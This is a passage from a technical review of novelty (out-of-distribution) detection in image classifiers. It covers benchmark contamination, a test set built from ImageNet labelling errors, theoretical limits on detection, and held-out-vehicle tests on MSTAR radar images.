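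A photograph in the Textures dataset may show a honeycomb, which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts the photograph as familiar is right, but a benchmark that treats everything in Textures as novel counts this as a miss.

The researchers who introduced NINCO in the 2023 paper *In or Out?* measured how common this problem was. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, they drew 400 images from each of 11 popular novel sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. The number left varied widely:

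| Novel set | Images left out of 400 | EVA02-L miss rate, full set | EVA02-L miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |

In Species and Places, more than half of the sampled "novel" images contained something familiar. Both are older test sets that OpenOOD v1.5 does not use for ImageNet.

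Cleaning removes the reversal between NINCO and Textures. The miss rate on Textures drops to 9.7%, below NINCO's 16.9%. Only 288 Textures images remain, so its rate could be off by about 3.5 points in either direction, but that is too little to close the gap. Both near sets are again harder for EVA02-L than all three of OpenOOD's far sets, even though it is a strong network and misses many fewer images of both kinds than ResNet-50 does.

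Mahalanobis++ did best on Textures both before and after cleaning, so its figures also give a rough idea of how it handled the removed images. If the sample of 400 is typical, 28% of Textures images contain familiar objects. The overall miss rate of 21.2% then implies that the detector accepted about half of those images, compared with a tenth of the others. It accepts 95% of images from ImageNet itself, so many of the removed pictures were probably unusual views of familiar things, such as a close-up of part of an object.

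Contamination affects near sets as well. Nearly half of the sampled SSB-hard images contained ImageNet objects, and removing those images cut EVA02-L's miss rate by nine points. The OpenOOD and PLUS results use the full SSB-hard set, so they probably make detectors look worse on near novelties than they are. NINCO gives a more reliable figure because people checked each image. On NINCO, the best PLUS combinations reached 85% to 88%, compared with 92% to 96% on the far sets. The gap between near and far novelties remains but is smaller than the combined near average suggests.

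### A test set made from labelling errors

Even after cleaning, NINCO's pictures may differ in style from ImageNet's because they come from outside it, and a detector can use that difference to spot them. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for novel objects inside ImageNet itself.

They started with ReImageNet, a project that relabelled the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Its annotators left 2,597 images without any of the 1,000 labels, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Two trained annotators then examined each of these images independently, with a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also compared each image with the known classes it most resembled and those people most often confused with its original label.

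The annotators counted an image as novel only if they could name the object and no ImageNet object was visible anywhere in the picture. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to reach the same verdict. The process produced three groups:

| Verdict | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, with a specific label | 655 | 25% |
| Contains a known ImageNet class | 962 | 37% |
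| Ambiguous, left out | 980 | 38% |

Even careful annotators had trouble deciding what was new. ReImageNet had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but 197 of them turned out to contain an object from one.

The 655 novel images make up Fi-ImageNet-1k and cover 522 different things. In 358 of the images, the object is a close relative of the class in the original label. For example, a tayra, a South American mammal, is labelled as a weasel, and a concert tuba is labelled as a French horn. In others the likeness is only visual, as with a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

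EVA02-L missed 65.0% of these images, almost four times its miss rate on NINCO. All eight networks did worse on the new set than on any of the 14 older test sets, by 7 to 18 points. For EVA02-L, the gap between the new set and the hardest older one was 16.8 points. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, because with 655 images, random variation would shift a miss rate by less than four points in either direction.

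Stronger networks helped much less here than on the older sets. From ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, misses fell by only 19%, compared with 72% on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the test to 30 classifiers with between 5 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and the best miss rates ranged from 82.9% to 64.4%. In seven pairs of networks that differed mainly in their training data, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the miss rate each time, by 4.7 points on average, which is a small gain compared with the number of images still missed.

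### What the difficulty of the new set means

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k passed a human check with the wrong label when ImageNet's makers collected it, so the dataset is not a random sample of near novelties. A tayra that nobody could mistake for a weasel would not be in the dataset. The 65% miss rate therefore applies to novel objects that had already misled people, and the rate for ordinary close relatives of known classes is probably lower.

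Results from eight CLIP-type networks support this reading. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a version of the softmax score to measure how clearly each picture's features matched the name of one known class. Averaged over the eight networks, this score missed 83.1% of the images showing close relatives of a known class. It missed 75.6% of the others, such as the sky labelled as wool, but only 60.9% of the images in NINCO. Being closely related to a known class added some difficulty, but even the unrelated images, which had also once been mistaken for something familiar, were harder than NINCO.

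ImageNet's training images went through the same kind of collection process as its validation images, so they presumably contain similar mistakes. If some training images of tayras are also labeled "weasel", the network has learned to classify tayras as weasels. Accepting a tayra image is then consistent with the training data, even though the image counts as novel under the class list. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the 65% it explains.

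The selection makes the set less useful for predicting how a detector will handle ordinary new objects. Because its images already fooled people, the set is arguably closer than NINCO to the problem of detecting objects designed to pass as familiar. But the images are still everyday photographs, and nobody made the objects in them to deceive a sensor.

### A supposedly novel class in the training data

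Including familiar objects in a set meant to be novel makes a detector look somewhat worse than it is, and a more serious mistake can make a working detector look worse than guessing. Balachandran found an example of the latter in July 2026 while checking a detector on a collection of scanned documents (*Decodable but Not Detectable*, 2026).

The detector temporarily switched off random parts of a transformer, recorded how much the transformer's features changed, and used a Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the pattern of changes was. With memos as the novel class, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, which means it usually ranked memos as more familiar than the documents that really were familiar.

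The reason was that memos were not new. The network had learned them as one of its classes, and the detector's own model of familiar documents included the memos from the training data. Whoever builds a near test can easily make this mistake, because the known classes are an obvious place to look for something that resembles the other known classes. Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and trained the network again. The same detector now had an AUROC of 91.1% on the same class:

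| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching-off detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis on ordinary features | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbour on ordinary features | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier shown examples of memos | 100% | 98.5% |

Balachandran's test, based on the pattern in the last row, looks for such leaks without retraining the network. If the network has already learned a class, a classifier trained on labelled examples can easily separate that class from the others, but a detector that treats it as familiar won't flag it. The test therefore reports a suspected leak when the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the best detector's is below 65%. In a trial on CIFAR networks, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

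Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard combinations of networks and novel image sets. The test flagged only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novelty. That pair has no leak but is hard for distance scores. The audit is reassuring about the CIFAR benchmarks, but it did not cover SSB-hard, NINCO or any other near set for ImageNet.

The same paper retracts an earlier version's claim that the gap between the classifier with examples and the detectors without them grew as novelties came closer. The earlier version had reported a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance, but its measure of distance was itself a detection score, so the finding was circular. With a separate measure of distance, the correlation was −0.035, which is practically zero. The clean results still showed a gap, usually of 2 to 10 points for near novelties, but no longer provided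 evidence that it widened steadily with closeness.

### Learning the dataset instead of the novelty

Tests can also mislead when a detector has learned from examples of novel data. Researchers usually test such a detector on unseen images from the same novel dataset. A good score shows that the detector hasn't just memorised individual images, but it may have learned only what images from that dataset look like, rather than anything about novelty.

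Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference in October 2026. They fitted detectors on half of a novel dataset and tested them on the other half, as researchers usually do. Then they fitted the same kinds of detector on the other novel datasets in the benchmark, holding out the test dataset completely. They used OpenOOD's novel sets with 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. These were the average AUROCs:

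| What the detector learned from novel data | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

A simple linear detector that used every feature was almost perfect on the usual ImageNet test. It lost most of its advantage when tested on a dataset that was not used in its training. On CIFAR-100, it did six points worse than a score that was not trained on any novel data.

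Lee and Kang explain the loss with a formula for linear detectors. For a novel dataset t, let Δₜ be the difference between its average feature vector and that of the familiar data. A detector fitted on dataset t scores inputs along the direction of Δₜ. A detector fitted on other datasets scores them along the average direction of those datasets instead, and θₜ is the angle between the two directions. The loss is

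$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{other}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

where d′ is the distance between the average scores of novel and familiar inputs, in standard deviations. The formula measures lengths and angles relative to the spread of the features, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

Suppose Δₜ has length 3, which gives a detector fitted on that dataset an AUROC of 98.3%. If the other datasets lie in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the loss is 0.3 and the AUROC is still 97.2%. With a cosine of 0.4, the loss is 1.8 and the AUROC drops to 80.2%. In Lee and Kang's tests on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses fell in almost exactly the same order.

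The direction depended mainly on whether the detector could identify which known class an input was close to. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances from an input to all the known classes in a fixed order, so it could learn, for example, that pictures in one novel dataset tend to lie near "honeycomb". A second detector received the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which hid the classes they belonged to. On ImageNet, holding out the dataset lowered the first detector's score by 8.3 points and the second's by 3.1. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

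This problem does not undermine OpenOOD's results for ordinary post-hoc detectors. Many of those detectors have one or two settings that researchers choose on a separate validation set, and Lee and Kang found almost no inflation when they chose a single constant this way. Only detectors that learn many weights from novel examples are at risk.

The finding weakens one piece of evidence about near novelties. Long and colleagues' linear probe separated SSB-hard from ImageNet almost perfectly, but it was trained on half of SSB-hard. This is the usual test in Lee and Kang's comparison, so part of the probe's score may come from learning where SSB-hard's classes lie. Such a score doesn't show that a detector could recognise a new class it wasn't trained on.

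## Why close novelties pass as familiar

A detector judges whether an input is new from features that the network learned for a different job, telling the known classes apart. The argument that this lets close novelties through has four steps:

1. A post-hoc detector works only from the network's features, or from logits and probabilities computed from them.
2. Training strengthens features that separate the known classes and gives the network no reason to keep others.
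3. A new class that shares a known class's features therefore lands near that class in feature space.
4. Its novelty score is then ordinary, so the detector accepts it.

The first step is true by construction. If two inputs have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), their softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are also the same, however different the inputs look. The other steps are claims about real networks, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Much of it comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, in which Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues looked for the causes of detection errors.

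### Features that training discards

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur or legs would be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs also have fur and legs.

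A network can confuse a novelty with a known class even when the two don't look alike to a person. In another test, the same researchers trained LeNet-5, a much older and simpler network, to tell cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

These are extreme cases, because a network with two or three classes needs very few features. A network with more classes has to keep more, which is presumably why the one that had learned 100 dog breeds did better on unseen breeds than the one that had learned only "dog".

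In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a training penalty called CenterLoss, which pulled the features of each CIFAR-10 picture towards the average for its class. This improved classification but lowered the average AUROC on novel pictures from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop fits the argument, but it is small, and none of the novel sets was particularly close to CIFAR-10. They were house numbers, random noise and CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10's. Ray had also trained part of the detector on other pictures of house numbers.

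### Features that a new class shares

Even a network with many features may have none that responds to what is new about an object. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. Random noise gets a high novelty score because it activates few of the features that known classes activate. A new vehicle with every feature of a known truck plus an unusual antenna would activate the truck features as usual. If no feature responds to the antenna, the vehicle gets the same score as the known truck.

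Two later papers support the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) compared two ways of fitting larger novel pictures to the small CIFAR-10 format. Shrinking a picture keeps the overall shape of its objects, while cropping breaks it up. The detector did better on the cropped pictures, which had fewer familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) added a measure of what a network's existing features do not explain in an input, which reduced missed anomalies.

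Shin and Kim describe the same pattern in ImageNet networks. Inputs from each known class activate certain features especially strongly. Far novelties mostly fail to activate the features of the class the network assigns them to, but near novelties activate those features much as familiar inputs do.

The overlap is still incomplete. To measure it, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe on familiar and novel features, as Long and colleagues had done, and called the probe an oracle. Even the oracle made errors on ImageNet-OOD, one of their novel sets, which consists of ImageNet-21K pictures from classes outside ImageNet-1K. With features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%.

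Li, Lu and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a classifier with curved boundaries might separate some of the remaining pictures. But the oracle made errors even though it had also trained on examples from the same novel dataset.

A shortfall of about 5 points is small compared with ordinary detectors' shortfall on close novelties. A strong network's features therefore distinguish most close novelties from familiar inputs, and the third step of the argument explains only some of the misses.

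### Useful features among irrelevant ones

Most of the remaining misses occur because a detector has no way to identify which features matter. The Mahalanobis score combines deviations along every direction in feature space, although a given novelty may stand out along only a few. Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much this lowers detection performance in four networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the main directions of variation in familiar and novel features together and kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to these directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

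No one could make that selection in practice, because it requires the novel data. The selection also didn't transfer from one novel dataset to another. With a small transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but clearly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

Logit-based scores can also mislead because they measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so a network is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores was only about 60%. Novel pictures can also pass as familiar. ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of stripes from Textures as about familiar pictures, and every logit-based score the team tested on them did about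 as well as guessing. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident errors of this kind on new classes that closely resemble known ones.

Some methods try to separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about the network itself. They train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights for one, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. But the disagreement is about which known label applies, and it shrinks as the familiar training data grows. Li, Lu and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added familiar examples, the uncertainty shrank and novelty detection got worse, until the method did little better than an ordinary classifier. With unlimited familiar data, the networks would agree everywhere, even on inputs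 from new classes.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much each of these problems can weaken a detector. Suppose the detector takes one measurement, x, of each input, and that x is normally distributed for familiar inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector accepts an input if |x| is below 1.96, so it accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

A new class with the same spread but a mean of 6 is far from the familiar data, and the detector accepts only about 3 in 100,000 of its members. If the mean is 1, the detector accepts

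$$\Phi(1.96-1)-\Phi(-1.96-1)\approx 0.83$$

of them, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. If the new class differs only in a feature that the network has discarded, its measurement also follows N(0,1). The detector then accepts 95%, exactly as it does for familiar inputs.

Knowing something about the new class helps only a little. Suppose engineers know that its values tend to be higher than familiar ones. They can then accept every x below 1.645, which still keeps 95% of familiar inputs but puts all the false alarms on the high side. For the class with a mean of 1, this lowers the miss rate only from 83% to 74%.

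A better measurement helps far more. If the new class is shifted by 4 on a second measurement, a detector that tests only that measurement, with the original limits of ±1.96, misses just 2% of the new class.

A detector can miss a large shift in one measurement if it doesn't test that measurement separately. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements, all following N(0,1) for familiar inputs, and the new class is shifted by 4 on just one of them. If we don't know which one, we can have the detector add up all 100 squared values, which in this case gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. The threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs is about 124. At that threshold, the detector misses about 71% of the new class, because ordinary variation in the other 99 measurements hides a shift that would be obvious if the shifted measurement were tested alone.

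### The best test depends on the novelty

A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the test that catches the most members of a new class for a given rate of false alarms. The best test flags an input if it is sufficiently more probable under the new class than under the familiar data:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} > c$$

The constant c sets the rate of false alarms. If the new class has mean δ and the same spread as the familiar data, the ratio is

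$$e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$$

When δ is 1, the ratio rises with x, so the best test flags high values. The 74% miss rate is therefore the lowest any detector can reach using this measurement with 5% false alarms. A larger network or more data on familiar cases would not lower it.

When δ is −1, the ratio falls as x rises, so the best test flags low values. A detector that flags high values would miss 99.6% of this class. The original rule, which accepts |x| below 1.96 as familiar, is a compromise that misses 83% whether δ is 1 or −1.

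A detector can also miss a new class because its members are too typical. Suppose the class has the same mean as the familiar data but half the spread, as might happen if every member were a copy of one average specimen. The likelihood ratio of new to familiar is then highest at the mean, so the best test flags the most ordinary values. The usual rule accepts 99.99% of this class as familiar, a higher share than it accepts of the familiar inputs themselves.

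Every detector relies on an assumption about what novelties look like, usually that they lie towards the edges of the familiar data or beyond them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee results better than chance without such an assumption.

### Limits on what familiar data can teach

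More familiar data might help a detector learn the boundary of the known classes more exactly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this works in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if one training method, given only familiar examples, approaches the error of the best rule available to it in every situation as the number of examples grows.

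They write the overall error as a weighted average of the errors on familiar and novel inputs, where α is the share of novel inputs:

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Suppose 30% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones fall in a region where the two overlap, and the rest are easy to tell apart. A rule that accepts everything in the region as familiar misses 40% of novel inputs, while a rule that flags everything in it raises false alarms on 30% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are novel, the overall error is 0.4% for accepting and 29.7% for flagging. If 90% are novel, it is 36% for accepting and 3% for flagging.

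The best rule therefore changes with α, but familiar examples contain no information about α. A detector trained on them has to settle on one rule, and more examples of the same kind cannot show whether it chose the right one. Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

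Here inf means the lowest error that any available rule can reach or approach. The condition requires that a single rule can do as well as possible on both familiar and novel inputs. In the example, the right side is zero because one rule makes no errors on familiar inputs and another makes none on novel inputs. The left side is above zero whenever both kinds of input occur, because no single rule avoids errors on both.

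Fang and colleagues proved that overlap violates the condition if some available rules make no errors on familiar inputs and others make none on novel ones. They also proved that detection is not learnable over the set of all possible situations unless every available rule divides inputs into familiar and novel in the same way, in which case there is nothing to learn about novelty.

Removing the overlap is not always enough. Finite training data leaves gaps around and between the examples, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone which gaps belong to known classes. Fang and colleagues showed that for fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this requirement, but the guarantee doesn't include how many training examples are enough,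 and there are far too many possible pictures for any dataset to cover.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extended these results using a weaker standard, under which the amount of data needed can vary from one situation to another. Detection is still not always learnable, even without overlap. It becomes learnable if the familiar inputs fill a convex region and all novelties lie outside it. A convex region contains the entire line segment between any two of its points, so a detector can safely accept anything that lies between familiar examples. This assumption fails when a new class has features that lie between those of two known classes.

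The theory offers some support for the distinction between near and far. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both label and style, which is how they describe far-OOD. This conclusion does not depend on how any benchmark grouped its datasets. But the impossibility results rule out only a guarantee that covers every novelty in a set. They don't predict a miss rate, and a detector may still do well on a particular close novelty.

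### Modelling the inputs instead of the classes

Generative models can also miss novel inputs, even though they seem to avoid the problem of discarded features by learning the distribution of the familiar inputs and not just the differences between classes. Such a model can estimate the probability density p(x) of an input and flag it if the density is low. However, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes in its review of the field that generative models sometimes assign higher densities to novel datasets than to their training data.

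Li, Lu and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of the familiar data's density, p(x), would be the wrong quantity for detecting novelty. The Neyman–Pearson ratio divides the density of the new class by p(x), so p(x) gives only the denominator. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow N(0,1), novel ones follow N(2,1), and a model N(μ,1) scores each input by how improbable it is. With μ at 0, the model describes the familiar data perfectly and gets an AUROC of 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data very badly, but the AUROC rises to 92.1% because the score then ranks inputs by value, with larger ones counted as more novel.

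Density also depends on how we represent the data. Suppose we replace each x with its percentile among familiar inputs. This loses no information, but it spreads familiar inputs evenly from 0 to 100. Every value then has the same density, so density can no longer separate novel inputs from familiar ones. The ratio, however, stays the same.

A model can also be accurate about distinctions that are irrelevant to novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine familiar data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detailed model would then rate every dog as much more suspicious than any cat, although both are familiar.

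They found the same conflict in real models. They fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then deliberately made the Gaussians' shapes less accurate. As the fit to familiar data got steadily worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD got steadily better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture pictures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

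Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame missed novelties on inaccurate density estimates. They reject the idea that novelties worth detecting commonly lie where familiar data is dense. If novelties fall only where familiar inputs never occur, a perfect model would give them zero density and catch them all, so any miss must come from model error. In the N(0,1) and N(2,1) example, the two classes overlap, and even a perfect model ranks many inputs wrongly. Which explanation applies depends on whether the novelty overlaps with the familiar data. Something made to copy a familiar object is more likely to overlap than an unrelated photograph, so a better density model would probably help less against it.

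### Training without labels

Discarding features is also a problem for networks that learn without class labels. They train on a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered images are copies of the same picture. Yang, Yu and Desell proved that a detector built this way must fail under certain conditions, which they call label blindness.

Suppose an input has two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. In a picture of a face, x₁ might be the person's identity and x₂ the expression. The substitute task y₁ depends only on x₁. Training produces a compressed representation z by minimising

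$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\,I(z;y_1)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping what the task needs. Any information about x₂ adds to the cost without helping with the task. The best representation that still contains everything the task needs therefore has

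$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

If the known and new classes are different expressions, nothing in z separates them. Yang, Yu and Desell also proved that choosing which expressions count as known cannot restore the lost information, because expression is independent of everything the task uses.

Real features are rarely fully independent, so the proof describes an extreme case. Fano's inequality, a standard result, covers the cases in between. If half of the inputs are novel and the representation carries no information about which ones, any detector gets at least half its verdicts wrong. With a tenth of a bit of information, it still gets at least 32% wrong.

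The theorem also assumes that training compresses as far as possible, which real networks do not always do. The network that Long and colleagues trained to name objects, for instance, still detected rough line drawings fairly well. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore tested real detectors on adjacent novelties. They randomly held out a quarter of the classes in each of three datasets, repeated this three times and averaged the results. Faces has seven expressions, Stanford Cars has 196 combinations of make, model and year, and Food has 101 dishes. These were some of the AUROCs:

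| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Matching altered copies, Mahalanobis score | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Predicting rotations, Mahalanobis score | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden parts | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores on Cars | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The detectors in the middle three rows learned from each dataset without its labels, and on Faces and Cars they did little or no better than guessing. The first of the three did somewhat better than guessing on food, and fairly well on adjacent splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike.

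Labels helped but did not solve the problem. The softmax score's FPR95 on Cars was 88.8%, compared with 95% for guessing under either definition of that measure. The network trained with labels had learned to separate about 147 kinds of car, but evidently either it lacked many of the features that distinguish the other 49, or the score did not use them.

### Whether large networks already have the features

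One objection is that a network trained on an enormous range of pictures should already have features for most distinctions, however short its final list of known classes. The result for CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP, supports this. CLIPN used no training pictures from Stanford Cars but beat the network trained on them by 12 points. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to its earlier training data, in which many captions name a car's make and model.

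Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar effect across 54 networks. Those first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with nearly the same accuracy on familiar pictures. As with EVA02-L on SSB-hard, the earlier training had probably covered the supposedly new classes. The claim that nothing in training preserves the features a detector needs is weaker for broadly trained networks.

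Earlier training helps less when it did not teach the right distinction. On Faces, the CLIPN score that did best on Cars had an AUROC of 44.2%, and the best of the three scores reached only 58.7%. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that captions containing "angry" don't always accompany angry faces, and one such caption describes a picture of a fist.

Having the right features is also not enough if the detector can't isolate them. Using four logit-based scores, Li, Lu and colleagues found that the largest DINOv2 network missed 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score, while ResNet-50 missed 77% to 82%. The improvement is large, but the oracle's AUROC of nearly 95% shows that DINOv2's features contained much more information than these scores used. The oracle outperformed the best existing detector on all 12 networks in this comparison. Using the novel data to choose directions recovered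 much of the difference, as it had for smaller networks.

Broad training is least likely to help with things that did not exist when the data was collected. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example that no dataset compiled today, however large, can include diseases that appear later. They contrast this with Second World War aircraft, a closed list of types that a dataset could in principle cover completely.

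## Tests on radar images of military vehicles

The most direct public evidence of how detectors handle new military objects comes from tests on radar images of tanks, trucks and personnel carriers, with some vehicle types held out of training. The results only partly match the pattern from photographic benchmarks. In the one main study that tested both held-out vehicles and foreign images, the vehicles were harder to detect than the foreign images for one version of the classifier and easier for the other.

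### The images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures from radio echoes instead of light, so it works day and night. The radar sends out pulses from different angles, and a computer combines the strength and timing of the echoes into one image. Discarding the timing leaves a grey picture in which bright points mark strong echoes (*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2026). Lee and Kim (2024) note in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* that these pictures are noisier than photographs and that different vehicles produce similar echoes.

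Most research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA. The images date from 1996 and have a resolution of 30 cm, according to *A Combined CNN-LSTM Network for Ship Classification on SAR Images*. The usual version has ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°.

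SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs 1,345 real MSTAR images with simulated versions of the same views. It also has ten vehicle types, five from the list above and five American ones, including the M1 and M60 tanks.

Classifiers do very well on the standard test. Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017) reached 98.2% accuracy on it in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*. But every test image showed a vehicle on the list, from an angle only two degrees away from that of the training images. If a fifth of the vehicles in the images were unlisted, the classifier's overall accuracy would drop to about 79%, which the standard test would not show.

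### Held-out vehicles and foreign images

The study that tested both kinds of novelty is Inkawhich's *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Inkawhich first trained a ResNet-18 without labels on about 100,000 other radar images. About 90% of these showed ships or similar objects, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. Inkawhich then froze the network and trained a small classifier on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles, with 1 to 25 labelled images of each. The other three vehicles were the closest novelties, followed by simulated radar images of vehicles, then handwritten digits and random noise.

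Inkawhich trained one version of the classifier on the seven vehicles alone. The other version used outlier exposure, with the 100,000 earlier images as the outside examples. Training pushed the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the seven names whenever it received one of them. Both versions used a form of the softmax score. With 25 images per vehicle, these were the AUROCs, averaged over 250 runs:

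| Novel inputs | Seven vehicles alone | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles, grass background | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, road background | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

With outlier exposure, the results resemble those on the photographic benchmarks. The detector wrongly ordered 16% of pairs that included a held-out vehicle but only 0.5% of pairs that included noise. Without outlier exposure, held-out vehicles were the easiest novelties in the test, and the detector rated noise as more familiar than a known vehicle in 79% of pairs. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. A detector can therefore catch a fair share of unlisted vehicles and still accept noise.

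The results for the simulated vehicles are harder to interpret. These vehicles differ from the familiar images both in type and in being simulated, so the detector could have flagged them for either reason. Results also differed by 10 points between grass and road backgrounds.

More training images of the known vehicles helped mainly with detecting the held-out vehicles. With outlier exposure and one image of each known vehicle, the AUROC was already 98.5% for noise but only 56.0% for held-out vehicles, barely better than guessing. Inkawhich used at most 25 images per vehicle, while the standard MSTAR training set has hundreds, so the gap between noise and held-out vehicles might shrink further with the full set.

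### Rejecting confusers

Radar engineers call an object a confuser if it resembles a listed target but is not on the target list, and they call flagging such objects confuser rejection. Casasent and Nehemiah tested a filter for this on MSTAR in 2006, before today's neural networks.

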